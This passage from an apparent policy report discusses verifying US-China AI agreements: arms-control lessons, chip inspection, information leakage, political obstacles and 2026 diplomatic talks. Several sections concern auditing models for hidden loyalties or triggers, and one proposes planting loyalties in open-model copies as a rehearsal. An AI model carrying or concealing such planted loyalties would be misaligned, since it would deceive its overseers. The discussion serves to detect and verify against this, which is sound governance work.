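Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued early on that if governments prepared well, checking an AI treaty need not be harder than the problems arms control had already overcome. They would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and start a partial system whose gaps they could close once leaders wanted a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was also optimistic, finding that many AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology.

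Baker's argument is strongest for chips, which inspectors can count much as they counted missiles. It is weaker for searches for hidden loyalties, because the auditors may not know what they are looking for. Baker's optimism also depends on preparation that governments have hardly begun.

Daley is more worried about how the problems affect one another. A host that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle because it lets inspectors extract more secrets from the same records, including those collected years earlier.

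The cycle Daley describes for limits on computing power could be worse in a loyalty audit. Auditors can never try every name or trigger, so an opponent of the agreement could call any clean result worthless. The host could answer only by allowing more tests, each of which would reveal a little more about the model. The two governments could slow this cycle by agreeing before the first audit on which loyalties to look for and how much risk of missing one they would accept.

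Daley proposes designing each check so that the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers would also have to measure how much information leaked after repeated questions. Daley does not expect these steps to stop the cycle entirely, and considers them unproven against a hostile state.

Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear policy, argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but domestic and international politics have limited it more. They expect the same for AI. The end of New START inspections supports their view, since better instruments would not have changed Russia's mind.

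If politics is the main obstacle, a better audit computer will achieve little until the governments want an agreement. If Daley is right, the computer's design can itself make them more or less willing to agree. The INF Treaty offers some evidence for both views, since it depended on Gorbachev's new policy and probably also on a form of inspection that revealed little.

The disagreement matters less for what to do now, because Panda and McKeon also recommend starting the technical work before a political opening appears. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would require much shorter cycles, and Daley suggests starting with unofficial exercises or with exercises that each country runs on its own.

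Chinese and Western researchers are already working on the subject together. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published a joint paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check, and group the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and call for more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper is evidence that experts from both countries can discuss the details, but it commits neither government.

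Some American analysts doubt that even technical cooperation is wise. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that it could pass secrets to China. China would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but a lead of only months might matter if AI progress speeds up. RAND considers talks on subjects such as risk management frameworks safer. By this standard, a joint audit would be among the riskiest forms of cooperation.

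The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours parallel work, in which each country improves the safety of its own models and shares selected information about threats and tests. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina similarly prefers narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, to a sweeping framework, which the expert calls "unrealistic". Parallel work would protect secrets better than a joint audit, but neither government could be sure that the other had run its tests honestly.

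*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, comes closer to proposing an audit. Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and does not want developers to be the only ones holding the records. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further, proposing an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

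A rehearsal on an open model would avoid the worst of the secrecy problem. Researchers from both countries could plant loyalties in copies of a model whose weights anyone can download, then exchange the copies and test the rules on lists, reports and disputes. This proposal is an inference from a similar project, in which Britain and Norway practised warhead inspections using cobalt in place of nuclear material. The rehearsal would test the procedures and the auditors' skill, but not whether a company would open its best model to a rival.

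### What governments have agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

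On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have publicly come to an audit, but exchanging methods would not give either side access to the other's models. A week later, neither government had publicly explained even who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

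In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation. Bessent reported a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions inspections to check compliance. The same week, the US tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

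Some American researchers want to use the dialogue to prepare for verification. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Washington and Beijing develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and work on ways to verify them. It also wants national AI institutes to build the technical skills this would require. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

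Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, has proposed a Manchester Compact on AI. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that in early December the government was still seeking agreement on common safeguards, so the compact gives no country a right to inspect another's models. Even if the G20 adopted it, a company could perhaps meet the call for independent checks by hiring an evaluator such as METR instead of admitting a foreign government's auditors.
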